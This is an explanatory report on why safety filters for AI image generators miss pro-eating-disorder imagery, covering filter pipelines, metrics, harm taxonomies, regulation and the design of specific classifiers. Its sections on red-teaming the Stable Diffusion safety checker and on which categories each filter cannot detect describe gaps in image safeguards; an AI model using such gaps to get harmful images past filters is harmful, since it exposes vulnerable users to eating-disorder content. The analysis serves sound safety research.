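# Why safety filters for AI-generated images miss pro-eating-disorder imagery

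## Output filters and pro-eating-disorder images: the background

AI image generators turn a written description into a picture, and many commercial ones check the picture before the user gets it. They do this with an output classifier, a model that scores the image for unsafe content and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The best-known classifiers look for sexual content, and commercial systems usually add violence, hate and self-harm. Pro-eating-disorder imagery, meaning images that people make or use to encourage disordered eating or present it as desirable, doesn't fit neatly into these categories, and a filter that detects nudity well can still miss it.

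Even rare failures matter because these systems now handle so many images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says the company's tools generate 4 billion images a week. If one in a million promoted an eating disorder, that would be 4,000 a week from one company.

### From request to picture

A user submits a text prompt, sometimes with a photograph to edit. The first check is usually a prompt filter, which examines the text before the system generates an image. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on safety in text-to-image systems, reports that developers often build these filters on compact language models like BERT. These models are separate from the component that processes the prompt for the generator, so the filter and the generator can interpret the same words differently. If the generator is part of a chatbot, the chatbot may also refuse the request. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* described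 both checks in 2023.

If the request passes the prompt filter, the generator makes the image, typically by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The image can be more or less harmful than the request. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025), an interview study with 15 eating-disorder clinicians, researchers and advocates, points out that prompts with no mention of body ideals can still produce idealised bodies, because the web images used for training contain so many of them. A prompt filter has nothing to catch in that case, so only a check on the image itself could help.

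That check, the output classifier, normally runs once the image is complete, and the system then delivers the image or withholds it. *InGuard* also describes a newer method, FlowGuard, which inspects the half-formed image and stops the process early. Users can't always tell that an image has been withheld. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explain that a request for several images may return fewer because the filter has removed the rest.

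Current commercial systems repeat these checks at several stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that first screens the request against policy. A second model, trained to reason about content policies, then checks any text and images going into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Microsoft also applies its image-generation filters to both prompts and outputs, and Google Cloud distinguishes between a refusal by the model, a blocked prompt and a blocked response.

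A harmful picture therefore reaches the user only if every stage lets it through. For a set of harmful requests, the share that ends in a delivered harmful picture is a product:

share delivered = (share of requests that pass the prompt filter) × (share of those that yield a harmful picture) × (share of those pictures that the output classifier misses)

A tester who sees only the pictures a system returns can't tell how much its output classifier is to blame for the harmful ones. Suppose the tester sends 100 harmful requests to each of two hypothetical systems. In the first, the prompt filter stops 50 requests, the generator turns 40 of the other 50 into harmful pictures, and the output classifier blocks 10 of those. The second has no prompt filter, its generator turns 90 of the requests into harmful pictures, and its classifier blocks 60. Both systems return 30 harmful pictures, so the tester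 measures the same failure rate, even though the first classifier blocked a quarter of the harmful pictures that reached it and the second blocked two thirds.

Published results often have the same limitation. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through its whole safety system. For the larger of its two new models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safety system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the last figure doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. The blocked share covers the whole moderation system, so it doesn't show how well the final check on the picture works. The results by category have a row for self-harm, where 1.13% of prompts led to an unsafe picture being shown, but none for eating disorders.

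### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier receives an image as a grid of pixel values. A neural network condenses the grid into a much shorter list of numbers that represents what the picture contains, and a last step converts that list into a score for each category of harm, usually from 0 to 1. In an example from OpenAI's guide to its moderation tool, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8.

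Such a score measures confidence that the category is present. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate scores for probability and severity, and content can score low on one and high on the other. Microsoft sorts content into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and by default blocks content its classifiers rate medium or high.

The threshold turns the score into a decision. An image that scores 0.4 passes if the threshold is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.3. A lower threshold catches more unsafe images but also blocks more harmless ones, so whoever sets it is choosing which errors to accept. OpenAI warns developers who set their own thresholds that they may need to recalibrate them when it updates the underlying model.

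A system can also compute a score without using it to filter images. Google's Imagen generator can report a confidence score for a category named "Health", but Google Cloud states that it does not filter content on that score. So a picture may get through because the classifier gave it a low score, because the threshold was too high, or because no rule used the score. These faults need different fixes, since retraining the classifier would not correct a threshold that was too high.

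Researchers describe a filter's errors with a few standard measures. For example, a filter might check 1,000 images, of which 100 are unsafe. It flags 120 images, and 80 of those are unsafe.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged images that are actually unsafe, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall), here 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a filter cannot get a high F1 score by flagging everything or almost nothing. Accuracy is less informative because a filter that never flagged anything would still classify 900 of the 1,000 images correctly, compared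 with 940 for this filter.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of unsafe images in the set. Suppose we run the same filter, with the same error rates, on 1,000 images of which only 10 are unsafe. It catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 44 of the 990 safe ones. Recall is still 0.80, but precision drops to about 0.15, so most of the images it blocks are safe. Unsafe images are presumably much rarer in ordinary traffic than in a test set, so a company that filters ordinary traffic has a reason to set the threshold high.

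An overall score can hide a complete failure on one kind of harm. If 5 of the 100 unsafe images in the first example promote eating disorders and the filter misses all 5, those images are simply part of the 20 misses, and recall is still 0.80. Only a separate score for that category would reveal the failure.

### Eating disorders

Eating disorders are serious medical conditions. The American Psychiatric Association's *Eating Disorders* describes severe and often persistent disturbances in eating behaviour, together with distressing thoughts and emotions. According to a JAMA review, *Eating Disorders* (Attia and Walsh, 2025), 2% to 5% of people have one at some point in their lives. The common types include anorexia nervosa (restricting food with an intense fear of gaining weight), bulimia nervosa (bingeing and then trying to undo it, for example by vomiting), binge-eating disorder, and avoidant/restrictive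 food intake disorder (limiting food for reasons other than weight or shape). They can cause disturbed salt levels in the blood, a slow heartbeat, hormonal changes and bone loss.

Some of these conditions can be fatal. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, an English study of linked medical records, found that people with any eating-disorder diagnosis died at about 2.15 times the rate of people without one, after adjustment for other factors. For anorexia the ratio was 3.49. The study found no clear increase for bulimia, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a doubling. The ratio was higher in men (4.60) than in women (1.85), although eating disorders are more common in women and are popularly seen as an illness of young women.

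Body size is a poor guide to whether someone has an eating disorder. People with atypical anorexia have the features of anorexia without being underweight. *The impact of weight and race on perceptions of anorexia nervosa* explains that the symptoms are the same, including significant weight loss, but that clinicians identify atypical anorexia less often and treat it with less urgency. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* reports medical instability in up to 42% of patients despite a "normal" weight. In *A Weight‐Inclusive Approach to Restrictive Eating Disorders*, Nutter, DaSilva and Saunders (2025) propose that the field consider anorexia and atypical anorexia as one disorder that occurs across the weight spectrum.

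Conversely, some people are constitutionally thin without having an eating disorder. The umbrella review notes that their bodies differ physiologically from those of people with anorexia at a similarly low weight. A photograph therefore can't reliably show whether someone has an eating disorder, since a very thin person may not have one and someone with a life-threatening one may not look unusual.

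### What the images show

Thinspiration, the most common form of pro-eating-disorder imagery, consists of images or text that inspire or pressure people to reach an idealised thin body. Winecoff and Klyman define AI-generated thinspiration similarly, including pressure through culturally accepted dieting as well as extreme weight loss. Researchers have linked exposure to thinspiration with body dissatisfaction and symptoms of disordered eating.

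Images of emaciated bodies are the most recognisable type of pro-eating-disorder imagery. On social media, some of this material is called bonespiration, for its emphasis on protruding bones. Talbot, Gavin and colleagues (2017) treated it as a separate category in *A content analysis of thinspiration, fitspiration, and bonespiration imagery on social media*, which sampled images from three platforms. Many thinspiration pictures show less extreme bodies, slim and idealised like those often seen in advertising.

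Other pictures are close-ups of a body part, presented as proof of thinness. *Fitspiration and thinspiration* compared posts on Instagram, Tumblr and Twitter and found that bony body parts appeared more often in thinspiration than in fitspiration, the neighbouring genre that promotes exercise and health. But the fitspiration ideal was thin as well as fit, and both kinds of post reinforced restrictive eating.

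Before-and-after pairs put two pictures of a body side by side to celebrate the change between them. Winecoff and Klyman list pairs that relate to dieting, exercise or surgery. The last main type contains no thin body at all. One of their interviewees, the psychiatry researcher Ashley Moskovich, explained that images of fat bodies can serve as "reverse triggers", deterrents that motivate the viewer to lose weight. ("Fat" is the term some advocates prefer, since "overweight" implies that a correct weight exists.)

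Image generators can tailor pictures to the individual user, which magazines and social media could not do. A user can ask for a body with their own height, age, hair colour and ethnicity, only thinner. Another interviewee, Erin McAweeney of the research firm Graphika, worried about people editing photographs of already thin celebrities to make them even thinner. Winecoff and Klyman argue that because patients often set lower goals as they lose weight, a generator could keep supplying images that match each new goal.

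Whether one of these pictures is pro-eating-disorder depends partly on information outside the image. *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery*, a 2017 study of posts on Twitter and Tumblr, classed a post as "pro-ana" (a common label for all content in favour of eating disorders) if it showed a desire to engage in the behaviour, with no sign of wanting to recover and no recognition that the behaviour was harmful. That test relies heavily on what the person has written. A generated image has no caption yet when it reaches the output classifier, so the classifier has only the pixels to work with unless the system also passes along the user's request.

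A pro-eating-disorder image may contain nothing that a conventional filter would look for. A before-and-after pair can show the same person twice, fully clothed, in an ordinary room, with no blood, nudity, weapons, drugs or other banned objects. Either half would be unremarkable by itself. An emaciated body could also appear in a medical textbook or a report on a famine. A picture of a fat person is harmless in nearly every setting and becomes a deterrent only when someone uses it as one.

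Filters may miss pro-eating-disorder images for several reasons. The written lists of harms may omit eating disorders or fold them into a broader category, the training data may contain too few examples, and benchmarks may not test for such images. People may disagree about which images qualify, and models may be unable to judge thinness reliably. The harm may also depend as much on the viewer and the setting as on the picture. Finally, companies may set thresholds too high for a weak signal to trigger a block.

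## What the written harm lists say about eating disorders, and who writes them

Before a company can build or test a filter, it needs a harm taxonomy, the written list of harm categories and definitions that a policy, filter or benchmark uses. Most of the major taxonomies include eating disorders, so omission alone probably doesn't explain why filters miss pro-eating-disorder imagery. But they usually put eating disorders under self-harm, beside suicide and self-injury, and barely describe what an image that promotes one looks like.

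### Company policies and filter categories

OpenAI's 2022 content policy for its image generator DALL-E listed eating disorders under self-harm rather than under "public and personal health", which covered disease and treatment. OpenAI was therefore treating eating disorders as something people do to themselves and not as an illness. In Mozilla Foundation's *Computer says no*, a user whose prompt about environmental damage had apparently broken a rule couldn't work out which one from the policy's short list of categories, and asked who decides what counts as harm.

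OpenAI's later rules for ChatGPT and its video generator Sora, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, ban "content promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating". "Disordered eating" is broader than "eating disorders" because it can include harmful habits that don't amount to a diagnosis. But the ban is one line in a list of examples, and a moderator couldn't tell from it whether a picture of a slim, idealised body promotes disordered eating.

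Adobe defines self-harm content as content that "depicts, encourages, coordinates, or provides instructions for" suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Read literally, "depicts" covers much more than promotion, so a neutral picture of someone with an eating disorder would count unless an exception applied. This rule would also be hard to enforce from the picture alone.

Under its *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* policy for Facebook and Instagram, Meta removes instructions for extreme weight loss and content that mocks people with eating disorders. In its advertising rules, Meta also singles out side-by-side pictures of a body before and after weight loss or gain. This is unusually concrete, because software could look for that layout. Amazon's moderation service has a similarly specific label, "Emaciated Bodies".

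A usage policy sets out what people may not make, but a filter's categories determine which scores it produces. Winecoff and Klyman list the taxonomy behind the tool in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide among those that put eating disorders under self-harm. Microsoft's Azure filters, whose four main harm categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, do the same. Google's adjustable filters for its Gemini models cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, with no category named for self-harm or eating disorders. Winecoff and Klyman include Microsoft and Google among the companies whose tools can detect content that encourages disordered eating, but they say such tools often overlook subtle, clinically important signs.

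Some policies also have a general clause for harms they don't list. The 2024 rules for Microsoft's Image Creator, for instance, prohibited any other activity that "significantly harms other individuals". A clause like this lets a company act against a pro-eating-disorder image once someone reports it, but an engineer can't train a classifier on such a clause.

A harm list can give eating disorders their own category. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, lists "facilitating disordered eating" separately from suicide and self-harm among the "red line" harms it uses to assess AI products.

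### What a single self-harm score can hide

Winecoff and Klyman object to the broad self-harm label because it makes safeguards against eating-disorder content hard to assess. If eating-disorder images are a small share of the test set, a filter can miss all of them and still score well on self-harm. For example, if 20 of 200 self-harm images promote eating disorders, a filter that misses all 20 but catches 171 of the other 180 still has a recall of 85.5% for self-harm.

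More generally, recall for the category is an average weighted by the contents of the test set:

recall for self-harm = (share of eating-disorder images × recall on them) + (share of other images × recall on them)

A filter looks better when its test set contains few eating-disorder images. Cutting their share from 10% to 5% would raise recall to about 90% without any improvement in the filter.

The same problem affects the 1.13% failure rate that OpenAI published for self-harm. If 2% of the self-harm prompts were about eating disorders, more than half of those prompts could have produced an unsafe picture without pushing the category's rate above 1.13%. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be consistent with the published figure.

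The label "self-harm" may also steer people towards the wrong images. Pictures of suicide and self-injury often show a wound, a weapon or some other visible sign of harm, but thinspiration usually doesn't. People who restrict their food may not think of it as harming themselves, and Winecoff and Klyman note that many people with eating disorders don't recognise their behaviour as disordered. Someone who collects or labels examples of "self-harm" could easily leave out a picture of a smiling, fully dressed thin person.

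Companies have practical reasons for combining the categories, since the topics overlap and the response to a user can be much the same. Meta, for example, directs people who search for any of them to local support organisations. But a company could keep a shared policy and helpline message and still test its filter separately on each kind of image.

### MLCommons moves the boundary

Companies can also take their definitions from a shared benchmark. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, released the first version of its safety benchmark in 2024. The benchmark included eating disorders but, according to Winecoff and Klyman, covered only content that "enables, encourages, or endorses acts of intentional self-harm". It explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, both well-documented risk factors for eating disorders.

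That boundary works poorly for images. Much thinspiration works by making viewers dissatisfied with their own bodies, and it can do this without showing or recommending a disordered behaviour. Under the 2024 wording, a moderator could reasonably have classed such a picture as negative body image and ignored it.

The consortium used feedback on that version to develop AILuminate, a benchmark with 12 hazard categories. The AI Alliance, another industry group, summarises the current "Suicide and Self Harm" category as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse suicide, self harm, and eating disorders". The category still combines all three, but this shorter wording lists eating disorders separately from self-harm, so content no longer has to involve an act of intentional self-harm to qualify.

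AILuminate is also a test of written answers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes more than 24,000 test prompts per language for general-purpose chat systems, each judged on a single exchange. MLCommons selected Brainstorm Solutions, a company that grew out of a Stanford psychiatry laboratory, to evaluate responses in the suicide and self-harm category. This brings clinical knowledge to the judging of text, but developers can't learn from it what a harmful picture looks like.

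### The UK's legal definition

The most detailed public definition comes from British law. The *Online Safety Act 2023* has a separate category for content that encourages, promotes or provides instructions for an eating disorder or behaviours associated with one. This category is in the most serious tier of content harmful to children, along with pornography, suicide content and self-injury content, and above bullying and violent content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, services must act proactively against material in the top tier and use "highly effective age assurance".

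The Act also requires Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to publish examples of content it considers inside and outside these categories. Ofcom's *Guidance on content harmful to children* applies to synthetic images as well as real ones. It also covers content that inadvertently encourages or promotes an eating disorder, for example by making it seem glamorous or normal, whereas the first MLCommons definition depends on intention.

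Several of Ofcom's examples closely match the main types of pro-eating-disorder imagery. They include pictures that present emaciation as something to aspire to or romanticise protruding bones, and before-and-after pictures of weight loss. Ofcom also includes content that encourages disgust at bodies outside a thin or muscular ideal in order to motivate disordered eating. That could cover pictures of fat people used as a deterrent, a type of image most company lists don't mention.

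Ofcom considers pictures of very thin people acceptable when the presentation doesn't glamorise or promote an eating disorder, such as a picture of someone who has lost weight because of another illness. Journalism and academic research can also be acceptable, as can images of religious fasting or a holiday feast. Recovery content is usually acceptable, but Ofcom warns that a picture of emaciation can be harmful even as the "before" picture in a recovery story.

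The same photograph could therefore count as harmful or not, depending on how it is presented. Some evidence is in the pixels, such as a pose that emphasises thinness, a flattering visual effect or a slogan written across the picture. Other evidence is in the caption, the hashtags or the forum where someone posts the image, which a social network can examine but an output classifier can't.

The law also leaves out some AI chatbots. Its duties apply to search services and to services where users share content with each other. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and doesn't generate pornography. A thinspiration picture made with such a chatbot becomes subject to the Act when someone posts it on a social network, but the company behind the chatbot may have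 had no duty to block it.

The UK Government now has powers to change this. In February 2026 it announced an amendment that would let it make chatbots protect users from illegal content. This might not cover much thinspiration, because content that is harmful to children is often legal. According to Ofcom, eating-disorder content may be illegal when it intentionally encourages or assists serious self-harm, which is a much narrower test than harm to children. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to use their new powers more widely, especially to protect children.

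### The rules in the EU and Australia

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, but it has no comparable list of harmful content. National law can be more specific, as in Ireland, where the Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022 covers content that promotes or encourages behaviour characteristic of a feeding or eating disorder. In its *Online Safety Guidance Materials* (2025), the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán sets out what it expects from services on moderation, risk assessment and complaints.

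Australia's online-safety regulator registered industry codes in 2025 that aim to keep children away from age-inappropriate material, including pornography, material about self-harm and suicide, and content that promotes disordered eating. The codes cover AI chatbots as well as social media, including some services that the British Act leaves out. Like the British rules, they focus on children, although adults also have eating disorders.

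### What specialists would put on a list

Winecoff and Klyman describe the risks from the perspective of people who treat and study eating disorders. Winecoff works on AI policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology and previously researched eating disorders as a psychologist. Klyman does research at Stanford University. They released the study in December 2025 for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction.

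They recruited their 15 experts through personal contacts, then asked them to suggest others. Most were clinicians or academic researchers, but the group also included a dietitian, a fat activist, and a current and a former employee of Graphika. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Some experts knew little about AI, so the interviewers explained it or discussed more familiar technologies such as social media.

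The analysis was abductive, meaning it started from something existing theories didn't explain well and looked for a better account. Here, AI safety frameworks concentrated on explicit encouragement of disordered eating, while clinicians also worried about subtle influences that build up over time. Winecoff labelled passages in the transcripts using both concepts from earlier research and new ones that emerged from the interviews. After discussing these labels with Klyman, she grouped them into seven categories of risk. The experts then checked their quotations and commented on the interpretation.

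| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Generalised diet and health advice | Giving a standard diet plan to someone who may have an eating disorder |
| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Recommending dangerous ways to lose weight |
| Supporting symptom concealment | Helping someone hide an eating disorder from their family |
| Creating thinspiration | Generating images of emaciated or idealised bodies |
| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Rating a user's attractiveness |
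| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Suggesting relaxation exercises that draw attention to the stomach |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Portraying only thin, young white women as patients |

Thinspiration is the category most directly relevant to image filters. It also covers before-and-after images of gender-affirming care, and text such as dieting guides and idealised accounts of what someone eats in a day. Users may or may not reveal that they intend to use the result as thinspiration.

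The experts saw personalised images as a particular danger. Older magazines and television promoted a narrow ideal that many people could dismiss as irrelevant or impossible to achieve. The body in a picture may seem more attainable when the person shown shares the viewer's age and ethnicity. Winecoff and Klyman also cite research in which people with a history of anorexia fixated on both very thin and fat bodies, which supports including pictures used as deterrents.

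Other categories could involve images too. In the appendix, Adobe Firefly shows attractive women as uniformly thin, and Stable Diffusion depicts eating disorders with thin, conventionally feminine people, one of them partly nude. Winecoff and Klyman argue that such pictures can encourage harmful comparisons or reinforce stereotypes. But a filter designed to detect the promotion of eating disorders would be unlikely to block a picture of a thin, attractive woman, and blocking all such pictures would remove a large part of ordinary fashion and advertising imagery.

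The study is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how often AI causes harm. Winecoff and Klyman acknowledge that they didn't test AI systems systematically, so they can't say how common or severe the risks are. Their appendix contains only illustrative examples, and on the experts' recommendation they left out the most extreme advice and imagery. They also chose not to interview people specifically for their lived experience of eating disorders, partly because discussing triggering material could have hurt them. As a result, the study may miss how people actually use these systems and how the risks differ between disorders and demographic groups.

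Winecoff and Klyman's risk categories are also not a policy that a filter could apply. They set out to identify risks, not to develop ways of detecting or preventing them, and they accept that their categories overlap. The experts sometimes disagreed, for instance on whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful.

### How lists come about

OpenAI, Adobe, Meta and MLCommons all group eating disorders with suicide and self-harm. The similarity suggests that organisations borrow from one another or from common sources, although they may have chosen the same grouping independently. Borrowing saves work and makes results easier to compare, but organisations can also end up copying an early decision, such as using a single self-harm category, without reconsidering the reasons for it.

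Customers presumably also influence the lists, because a company that sells moderation software has an incentive to detect what its customers want to remove. Customers' requests are mostly private, so it is hard to tell how much demand there has been for an eating-disorder category.

Public scandals can quickly turn a harm into a political priority. Stephenson Harwood links Britain's recent legal changes to the controversy over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which people used to create "nudified" images. Ofcom acknowledged that it didn't have enough power to act against the tool. Scandals about nudity naturally lead to rules and filters for nudity. Politicians have paid attention to eating disorders too, and Winecoff and Klyman mention policymakers who urged AI companies to strengthen their protections.

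Press attention can also lead to rash laws when it creates a moral panic, or exaggerated public alarm. Some scholars have described British newspaper coverage of pro-eating-disorder websites this way. In *Don't panic don't panic*, Benbow concludes that the coverage wasn't a moral panic and that the sites are potentially harmful. He argues that misusing the term can trivialise online harms.

Legal lists change through a more open process. Ofcom consulted outside groups, including the eating-disorder charity Beat, on its draft guidance. Beat broadly agreed with the draft in its *Ofcom Consultation* response but identified areas for improvement. Ofcom must review the evidence on content harmful to children at least every three years, and its *Call for evidence* (2026) invited proposals for changing the categories.

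The first review led Ofcom to recommend in October 2026 that "body stigma" and "depression" content be added to the Act's second tier, Pinsent Masons' *Body stigma and depression content earmarked for stricter UK regulation* reported. Body stigma content shames or stigmatises particular body types or physical features. This category could cover some material, including pictures of bodies, that encourages people to dislike their bodies without mentioning an eating disorder.

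Ofcom had already found this boundary difficult. At a 2024 meeting of experts, the Mental Health Foundation said that body-image content and eating-disorder content "shade into each other", according to DRCF's *Body image content roundtable notes*. Participants also struggled to identify which content causes body dissatisfaction. A regulator can decide such questions partly case by case, but a filter needs a rule it can apply to every image.

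### The case for narrow lists

A longer list would not necessarily be better. Winecoff and Klyman accept that a light-touch approach can be justified when risks are limited, because free expression and access to information matter. Broad rules can also suppress legitimate work on health. When a journalist for The Intercept (2023) asked DALL-E 2 and Midjourney for artwork about abortion pills, neither produced it, and Midjourney had banned the word "abortion". A similarly crude rule about thin bodies could block an illustration for an article about anorexia, or a portrait of someone who is naturally thin.

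Art raises a similar problem. Ofcom recognises the importance of free expression, but treats a painting or poem as eating-disorder content if it meets the legal definition. Baker (2026), writing on the Open Rights Group's social media server, criticised the proposed depression category, which would include content that romanticises hopelessness or despair. His example was *The Death of Chatterton*, Henry Wallis's Victorian painting of a dead young poet. Baker called the proposal a new "priority offence", although Ofcom was recommending a category of content to restrict for children, not a new crime. His worry about art would still apply to a broad rule against romanticised images of thinness.

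Removing posts can also harm people in recovery. Winecoff and Klyman describe research on users whose posts were meant for support or self-reflection but were removed by platforms. Those users felt less connected to their community and less in control, which can make recovery harder. As a compromise, Meta allows some potentially upsetting recovery images but places them behind a warning screen and shows them only to adults. An image generator could take a similar approach, though it would still need to distinguish recovery images from thinspiration.

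Broad restrictions may also provoke evasion. After Instagram limited searches for certain pro-eating-disorder hashtags, users invented alternative spellings, which shows that a rule can become outdated soon after a company introduces it. The people who adopted the new spellings participated more and endorsed the content more strongly. This doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the stronger engagement, since the most committed users may have been the most willing to switch.

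Finally, narrow rules are easier to enforce. A moderator can often recognise an open wound without knowing who made the picture or why. To apply Ofcom's definition, the same moderator has to decide whether a picture presents emaciation as desirable, and reasonable people may disagree. A company that uses the narrower rule gets more consistent decisions but allows pictures whose harm depends on how people use them.

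## How the filters work and what they were trained on

A company can ban the promotion of disordered eating and still run a filter that can't detect it. Whether a filter covers a harm depends on whether that harm appears in both its categories and its training images. Companies reveal little about the images they use for training, but researchers and some companies have released filters along with their code, category lists and descriptions of the training data.

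A user who asks an image generator for thinspiration might get a photograph of a very thin young woman with prominent bones, smiling and posing on a beach. The picture contains no nudity, wound or weapon, so a filter would have to detect her thinness or the way the picture presents it.

### Comparing an image with a list of words

Stability AI publicly released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a safety checker but almost no explanation of how the checker worked. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the checker's design from its code.

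The checker passes each finished picture through CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers, and can do the same for a word or phrase. Its training brings matching images and text together, so a photograph of a dog should end up close to the word "dog". The checker holds the embeddings of 17 words and phrases. It compares the picture's embedding, v, with each stored embedding, c, by calculating their cosine similarity:

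cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ × ‖c‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so that only their directions matter. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the checker blacks out the picture if its score for any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

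The developers had published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a large dictionary through CLIP, which gave exact matches for 15 and close matches for the other two. All 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity. Three further concepts describe children, and if a picture resembles one of them, the checker lowers its thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts.

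The beach photo might score 0.15 against "nude", below the threshold of 0.19, and pass. CLIP's numbers may well reflect how thin the woman is, but the checker doesn't compare them with any concept related to thinness. Rando and colleagues also found that images of a starving child passed the checker. They showed only a few examples, but these suggest that even obvious emaciation didn't trigger it.

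The checker could still block the beach photo by accident. It rejected 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none that showed another celebrity or an unnamed man or woman in his place.

A developer could easily add "emaciated body" to the list. But a short phrase like this can't separate thinspiration from news or medical pictures.

### Learning from labelled images

Other filters learn from examples that people or software have labelled. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these filters that researchers commonly use to check generated images.

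One of these, NudeNet, includes a classifier that sorts images into "nude" and "safe", and a detector that locates exposed body parts. According to Qu and colleagues, the classifier was trained on about 160,000 automatically labelled images. The tool's documentation, PyPI's *An ensemble of Neural Nets for Nudity Detection and Censoring*, instead gives that figure for the second version of the detector. The first version used 12,000 images labelled by volunteers. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection says the full NudeNet dataset contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The Centre also found several images of child sexual abuse in the dataset, which suggests that nobody had checked the whole collection carefully.

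According to PyPI, the detector has a label for an exposed belly, so it might react to the beach photo if the woman's top is short, but it would react the same way to anyone else with a bare midriff. The classifier may even have learned to let pictures of clothed, very thin people through, since any in its training data would presumably have counted as "safe".

LAION, the organisation behind some of the largest public collections of web images, has its own detector for sexual content and nudity. The detector feeds CLIP's embedding into a small neural network trained on real images from one of those collections. The network is trained only to separate sexual images from others, so it can discard any information about body size in the embedding.

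Q16 is broader. It also starts with a CLIP embedding, but compares it with two "soft prompts", one for morally positive images and one for negative ones. The prompts began as two ordinary sentences describing an image as positive or negative. Training then repeatedly adjusted the sentences' embeddings to fit labelled photographs, so the final prompts no longer correspond exactly to any words.

The photographs came from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), in which people had rated images for their moral content. Q16's developers used images rated above 3.5 as positive examples and those rated below 2.5 as negative examples, 2,941 in total, and left out the rest. Many people would probably see nothing immoral in a picture of a smiling woman on a beach, so it would have been left out or used as a positive example.

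The MultiHeaded classifier, from an earlier project by Qu and colleagues, has five small components called heads, one each for sexually explicit, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Each head calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in an image's CLIP embedding. The team trained the classifier on only 800 AI-generated images. The "shocking" head might flag an extremely emaciated body, but probably not an attractive holiday photograph.

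### Reading a policy along with the image

A guard model is a vision-language model trained to judge images against a written safety policy. It can answer in words and sometimes give a reason. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model, although the model may not follow the new version well.

Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, describe a guard model from Google. It takes an image and one policy, and answers whether the image violates that policy. Software converts the likelihoods of the answers "Yes" and "No" into a score:

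score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood of each answer. T controls how sharply the score responds to the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and α moves the score towards 0.5. If T is 1, α is 0, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. A developer can then choose a threshold for the score, as with an older classifier.

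ShieldGemma 2 comes with policies on sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content. The dangerous content policy covers images that encourage activities that could cause real-world harm, with examples such as terrorism and instructions for suicide. Thinspiration arguably fits that description, but the policy doesn't mention eating disorders, and the model is instructed to follow the policy's specific wording without adding its own interpretation.

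Google trained the model on about 10,000 generated images per policy and 120,000 images from the web. To find the web images, it ran a text classifier over their captions and kept the images with more than a 10% estimated chance of a violation. This method would probably miss a thinspiration picture with an innocent caption about a day at the beach. Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, then labelled the training images.

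In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built guard models with nine harm categories. Their self-harm policy prohibits content that could encourage self-harm, or that romanticises or condones self-harm or suicide. It allows educational material and, like Google's policy, doesn't mention eating disorders. They started with SMID, which contained only a few self-harm images, and added pictures from Google and Bing until every category had at least 100. They don't report how many, if any, showed eating disorders.

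Meta's guard models do include disordered eating among the harms they cover. Llama Guard 3 Vision lists it under self-harm (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024). But Chi and colleagues designed the model for conversations about images, judging either a user's text and picture or a chatbot's written reply. They say it isn't meant to be an image safety classifier, and when Helff and colleagues used it as one, it missed nearly every unsafe image. The model's training data covers all its hazard categories, but Chi and colleagues don't say how many examples involve disordered eating.

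Llama Guard 4, its successor, keeps the same definition. Its training data contains about three text-only examples for every example with an image, according to NVIDIA's model description, so the model may have learned about disordered eating mainly from text. The standard category list in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* names the category "Self-Harm" without describing it. Unless developers add the full description, the policy text they send with the image won't mention disordered eating.

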